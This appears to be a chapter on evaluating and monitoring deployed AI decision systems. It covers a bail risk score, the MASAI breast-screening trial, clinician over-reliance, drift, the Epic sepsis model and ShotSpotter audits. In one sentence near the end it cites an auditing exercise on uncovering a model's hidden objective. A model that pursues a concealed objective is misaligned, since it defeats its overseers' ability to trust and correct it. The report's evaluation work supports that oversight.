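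The researchers also wanted to know how the score would do without a judge, although no case in the trial was decided that way. Among the 943 cases without the score, judges released 195 people for whom it would have recommended cash bail, and required cash bail from 89 whom it would have released. The outcomes for the 195 are known. Suppose 39 of them missed a court date. The score would then have been right about 39 people and the judges about 156, a difference of 117. Even if the score were right about all 89 others, it would still be 28 behind. So the researchers can sometimes rank the two without knowing every outcome. They found that using the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, and to more mistakes overall about violent crime. They report that a large language model also did worse than the judges.

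These results come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. They also gave needless bail the same weight as a wrong release. The score recommended bail more often than judges imposed it, so someone who cared much more about preventing crime might rank the judges and the score differently. Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, found that most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so whether people improve on a system evidently depends on the people and the system involved.

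### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a different combination, in which AI did part of the second radiologist's work. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, and the second can see what the first concluded. In the alternative that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists still made every decision to call a woman back for further tests.

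Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of "interval" cancers over two years of follow-up. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due.

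| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only 7 more false alarms. The detection rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), too large a difference to attribute to chance.

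But finding more cancers is only a proxy for the goal of having fewer women die or need harsh treatment. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never make a woman ill, and treating them only does harm. A system could raise the detection rate by finding more of these. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is favourable because the panel considers the mostly small, invasive tumours a sign of real benefit.

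Interval cancers are closer to the goal because screening failed to catch them in time. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and kill more of the women who have them. A system can't reduce their number by finding harmless tumours, since those would not have appeared between screenings.

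The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, a margin chosen with the reduced workload in mind. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the two groups differed by 11 cases and the standard error of that difference is about 13. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announces "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The researchers acknowledged that the study "was not powered to show superiority", according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

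Sensitivity, or recall, rose by a statistically significant amount, but mostly because screening found more cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group. It would have risen to 78% even if there had still been 93 interval cancers. Any harmless tumours among the 76 extra cancers found at screening would therefore count as an improvement.

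Altogether, the AI group had 420 diagnosed cancers and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap of 65, which has a standard error of about 28. The rest are probably cancers that radiologists without AI will find at a later screening, or that would never have caused illness. Results from the next round of screening would help show which. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

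MASAI also can't show synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The trade publication AuntMinnie reports that in another Swedish study, AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. MASAI did show that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as a larger number of radiologists without it, which may matter most to a health service short of radiologists. The trial tested one program at one reading centre, where nearly all the radiologists had more than two years' experience. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about a specific configuration. A clinic with less experienced radiologists would need to check its own results.

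### Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. An office can make both mistakes at once, so it should measure them separately. Counting how often officers follow the system's advice is not enough, because following it often is good only if the advice is correct.

In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the score's recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5 or 6 percentage points, so it could do little to improve or worsen decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on judges and concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

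Sánchez describes the opposite problem in medicine, where doctors follow AI advice that is wrong. In one experiment, radiologists of varying experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In a randomised trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in using AI; people who have been warned that a system makes mistakes still have to work out which answers are wrong.

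The benefits office could ask officers to record their own view of a claim before they see the model's score. It would then know how often the score changes their minds, and whether those changes improve their decisions. This takes extra time, and an officer who has already recorded a view may be more reluctant to accept good advice, so the office should try it on a sample of claims first.

Using a system can also weaken people's ability to work without it. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

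Loss of skill would also distort the office's measurements. If officers' own method found 270 overpayments instead of 300, the model's lead would grow from 50 to 80 without any improvement in the model. The office could watch for this with the 50 checks a month it reserves for the present method. After a year of these checks, the office would know the officers' success rate to within about 4 percentage points. A fall proportional to the one in colonoscopy, from 30% to about 24%, would be noticeable, but a fall to 27% might not be.

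### When to keep a person despite a measured loss

Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation a suitable standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the law requires an officer to make a decision, the office cannot use the model alone, so it needs to know only whether the officer does better with the model than without it. The office can still use the stricter comparison to work out what the requirement costs. Here, officers who change the list find 20 fewer overpayments than the model alone, worth €8,000 a month.

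Some reasons for keeping a person involved are about results, and the office can test these. A person might prevent rare but disastrous mistakes, such as stopping payments to someone about to be evicted. An average success rate would barely reflect the benefit, but the office can count such cases and weight them more heavily. If officers prevent none of these mistakes, safety is not a reason to accept the loss.

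Other reasons for keeping a person involved don't depend on accuracy. A claimant may have a right to be heard by someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, and a slightly higher success rate does not cancel that right. This reason is strongest when a decision takes something away from a person, and weaker when lower accuracy would severely harm other people, as it would if more patients died because a hospital kept a less accurate way of reading scans.

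The office can often avoid the conflict by keeping people only in the decisions where the reason for having them applies. Claimants have a strong interest in an officer deciding whether their payments stop, but much less in an officer choosing which files to open. The office could therefore use the model's list unchanged and have officers make every decision about payments, which would save the 20 overpayments without weakening the safeguard.

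The safeguard works only if officers use their own judgement. The office could test this by adding 20 invented files to the officers' work, each with a recommendation to stop payments when a careful reader would continue them. If officers approve 18 of these recommendations, requiring an officer's signature on each decision gives claimants very little protection.

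## How does an organisation know that a deployed system still works?

A trial measures how well the benefits office's model works at the time. The office may then use the model for years, while the claims, the officers and perhaps the model itself change. Drift is a change over time in the data, the users or the world that alters a system's performance, and it can happen without anyone making a mistake.

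Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. In the earlier figures, 20% of claims came from self-employed people, and the model found half of their overpayments and three-quarters of everyone else's. If the self-employed share grew to 30% and nothing else changed, overall recall would fall from 70% to 67.5%. The office could spot this by comparing each month's claims with the claims used in training. A change in how the facts of a claim relate to overpayment would be harder to spot. If a new rule let claimants keep more of their earnings, a recent rise in income might stop being a warning sign, but the claims themselves would look the same as before, so the office could detect the change only from new outcomes.

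Outcomes often arrive late. Officers record an overpayment when they make the check, but an appeal might take six months. If a change to the model in January led to more wrongful findings, the office would then make about 6,000 more checks before the first appeal decisions revealed the problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, lists late, costly or missing outcomes among the barriers to monitoring.

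People also change how they use a system. Officers may read a file less carefully once they trust the list, and claimants may start asking a chatbot harder questions. Surveys are a weak way to detect these changes. One workshop participant told NIST that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

A supplier can change the system without announcing it. The office can look for such changes by keeping a few hundred real questions with answers that officers have approved, and asking the chatbot those questions every week. It should ask each question several times, because a generative system can answer the same question differently on different days. A sudden fall in the score would suggest an update. The questions need replacing now and then, since they gradually stop resembling what claimants ask.

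### When success erases the evidence

When an organisation acts on a system's predictions and prevents the predicted events, it loses the usual evidence that the predictions were right. Suppose a hospital's model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 60 of those illnesses. The hospital's records show 40 illnesses among the 200 flagged patients, so the model's precision appears to have fallen from 50% to 20%. The records would be the same if a much worse model had flagged 200 patients, of whom only 40 would fall ill without treatment, and the treatment had no effect.

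| Among 200 flagged patients | Good model, effective treatment | Poor model, useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall ill without treatment | 100 | 40 |
| Cases that treatment prevents | 60 | 0 |
| Fall ill | 40 | 40 |
| Precision in the records | 20% | 20% |

Treatment also lowers measured recall. If the good model fails to flag another 50 patients who fall ill, its true recall is 100/150, or 67%, but recall calculated from the records is 40/90, or 44%. A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like the 60 whom treatment saved tend to stay healthy, and might stop flagging them.

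The hospital could correct the estimate by choosing 40 of the 200 patients at random and leaving them untreated. About 20 of them would fall ill, which is 50%, the model's true precision. Of the 160 treated patients, about 32 would fall ill, or 20%, so the effect of treatment is a reduction of 30 percentage points. But about 12 of the 40 untreated patients would fall ill who would have stayed well with treatment. With so few patients, the estimate of 50% also has a margin of error of about 15 points. To halve that margin, the hospital would have to leave four times as many people untreated.

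Randomly withholding treatment would be unethical if the illness could kill or disable and doctors already had good evidence that the treatment works. A hospital can't, for example, leave patients with suspected sepsis untreated to get better data. Random assignment is easier to defend when doctors don't know whether the treatment helps, or when there are too few places for everyone and a lottery is as fair as any other way to allocate them.

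A hospital can also randomise the alert and leave treatment to doctors, so that every patient still gets ordinary care. The comparison shows what the alert adds, but not what would happen without treatment, because doctors will treat some patients anyway. Withholding even the alert is hard to justify once good evidence shows that alerts save lives. The hospital could then compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly as ill, though this would provide little evidence about patients with very high scores.

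The benefits office has a milder version of the problem. Checking a claim does not undo a past overpayment, but claimants who know about the checks may report income changes sooner. If this reduced monthly overpayments from 500 to 400, a model with the same recall of 70% would find 280 instead of 350. An office that withdrew any model finding fewer than 300 would then withdraw one that had helped to reduce overpayments. The 50 checks a month that the office reserves for its present method would help it avoid this mistake. If that method still found 60% of overpayments, its success rate would drop from 30% to 24%. The model's rate would fall by the same proportion, which would suggest that there were fewer overpayments to find.

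### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. This means that when a stay with sepsis is compared with one without, the model gives the higher score to the one without sepsis more than a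 third of the time.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. He considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not what matters to patients or hospitals.

The timing of a warning matters just as much. The first model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order may be correct but give the doctor no new information. Counting such scores improves the AUC without making the warning more useful.

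Other hospitals' results varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with far more variation between hospitals than chance could explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. Epic's own figures could have been accurate for the three sites where it measured them and still have misled a hospital elsewhere.

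Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model in live use on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They also measured its performance before clinicians had acted, by counting only scores that came before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

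| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before patients met the definition of sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians had acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alert threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model performed better at every site than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Its performance also fell little when the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians had acted, whereas the old model had performed poorly on that test. A hospital still can't rely on another hospital's settings. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14.

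Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no usable warning for any of them, it found 60% of the other 70%, or 42% of all cases.

Staff also face many false alarms. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but leaves precision low.

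The outcome records had another weakness, with the opposite effect to the erased evidence described above. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert can prompt those orders and so help turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which is some reassurance. But all four health systems had already used the old model's alerts, so the earlier rate may have included the same effect.

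Running both models silently would have avoided the problem, but the researchers could not do that because the hospitals depended on the alerts. Their study was also not designed to show whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals used the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Who measures, and what they need to see

Hospitals could check Epic's figures because they had the scores and the medical records. Buyers of other systems often have less data and may accept whatever measure the contract specifies.

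ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to suspected gunfire. A 2024 audit by New York City's Comptroller found that the system met its contract's 90% accuracy standard in most of the city, largely because it missed few known shootings. But in the months that the auditors sampled, police confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 20% of alerts. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

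Both accounts can be true, because one is closer to recall and the other to precision. If police confirmed 122 shootings that the system had detected in a month and learned of ten that it had missed, the system would have detected 92% of the known shootings (122/132), regardless of how many false alarms it raised.

The company, SoundThinking, objected that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false, since officers may not find shell casings or witnesses. The police defended the system as a way to reach shootings quickly, including those that nobody reports by phone. The company's objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the system is accurate. If all 771 unsettled alerts were gunfire, precision in June 2023 was 95%, and if none were, it was 13%. The city can't tell from its records where in that range the true figure lies. It could narrow the range by having investigators thoroughly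 search a random sample of scenes, and it could set a standard for false alarms as well as for missed shootings.

An outside evaluator needs different access for different questions. To measure accuracy, the evaluator needs every score, the time and system version for each, and the later outcomes of all cases, including those the system did not flag. To measure whether the system helps, the evaluator also needs authority to assign some cases at random. Finding out why the system fails may require access to the training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

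Companies may refuse because logs can contain personal data that they may not legally share, and because some details are trade secrets. In the 2026 sepsis study, health systems avoided sharing patient data by each analysing their own patients with the same method, and the researchers combined only the results. Nobody needed Epic's formula to measure how accurate it was. A buyer can write this sort of access into the contract before signing, when it has the most bargaining power.

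A single audit also goes out of date. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events, and asked how to build something lasting. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, proposes using several evaluators with different incentives, regularly reviewing whether each metric still tracks what it should, and letting metrics expire unless someone revalidates them. It compares the danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. However, an organisation that keeps replacing its metrics can't see a trend, so it could run the old and new measures side by side for a few months before dropping the old one.

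### What official bodies and researchers propose

Rao and colleagues list six things to monitor: whether a system still functions, its infrastructure, how people use it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects. How people use a system came up more often, relative to other topics, among workshop participants than in published research, which suggests that researchers have neglected it. Their report documents problems and open questions, such as who should monitor and how often, but does not give a procedure for monitoring.

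The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is at a similar stage. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) noted that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as patients and clinical practice change. The agency asked hospitals and companies which measures they use, what prompts a closer look, and how they define a decline in performance. It sought methods already in use at scale, and said the request was neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed in December 2025.

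*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage evaluation that starts from the workplace instead of the model. Evaluators ask the people affected what worries them, design a test for it, run the test with realistic users, analyse the results, report them to decision-makers, and keep monitoring. In the paper's example, a school worries that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot, so evaluators track observable signs of this over time, such as how often people accept an answer without reviewing it.

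Such a test could detect harm that no accuracy score measures. At the benefits office, it might reveal that officers had stopped reading files. But the school example only illustrates the method and does not test it, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may be unable to do the work alone. A small office could carry out the first stage cheaply by asking officers and claimants each year what has got worse.

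### When to retrain, restrict or withdraw a system

An organisation should choose its triggers for investigation before performance falls, for the same reasons that it sets its thresholds before a test. The triggers have to allow for chance variation. The benefits office's model finds 350 overpayments in an average month, with a standard deviation of about 15. If the office investigated every month with fewer than 320, it would have an almost one in four chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if the model had not changed.

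Averaging over a quarter works better. A model that still works has about a 1% chance of averaging below 330 over three months. If its true average had dropped to 320, the same threshold would detect the drop about 88% of the time. Detection can take three months or more, which is acceptable for lost money but not for serious harm.

| What the office observes | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 330 overpayments a month on average over a quarter | Find the cause, and retrain if the model has become worse |
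| Checks on one group do more harm than good for two quarters | Restrict the model, and let officers choose that group's claims |
| The supplier changes the version without notice | Go back to the old version or to officers until the new one passes the office's tests |
| Fewer than 338 overpayments a month on average over a year | Withdraw the model unless a revised version passes a new test |
| A payment stops without an officer's decision | Suspend the system at once |

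The model must find 338 overpayments to cover its full cost when the present method finds 300. If the model still found 350 on average, its average over a whole year would fall below 338 less than 1% of the time. If overpayments became rarer, the present method would also find fewer, so the office would have to recalculate the 338 threshold from its reserved checks before withdrawing the model.

The office should also look for the cause before retraining. If the model's success rate has fallen but the present method's has not, the model has probably drifted. If both have fallen, there may be fewer overpayments to find, or officers may have lost some of their skill. A broken data feed should be repaired, because retraining on its output would build the fault into the new model. When retraining is the right response, the training records should include randomly chosen claims, and the office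 should compare the old and new models on the same recent claims before switching.

NIST's playbook also recommends taking a system out of use when its risks exceed what the organisation has agreed to tolerate, or when the organisation can't fix a problem in time. It advises keeping the records for later investigation, finding the root cause, and setting conditions for bringing the system back. Federal agencies must also, by law, stop using a high-impact system that performs badly.

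All of this requires an alternative that the organisation can fall back on. The hospitals in the sepsis study could not switch off their alerts even for a test. The benefits office can maintain its alternative through its 50 reserved checks a month. Once a year, it could also have officers choose every check for a week without the model, to test whether they can still do it.
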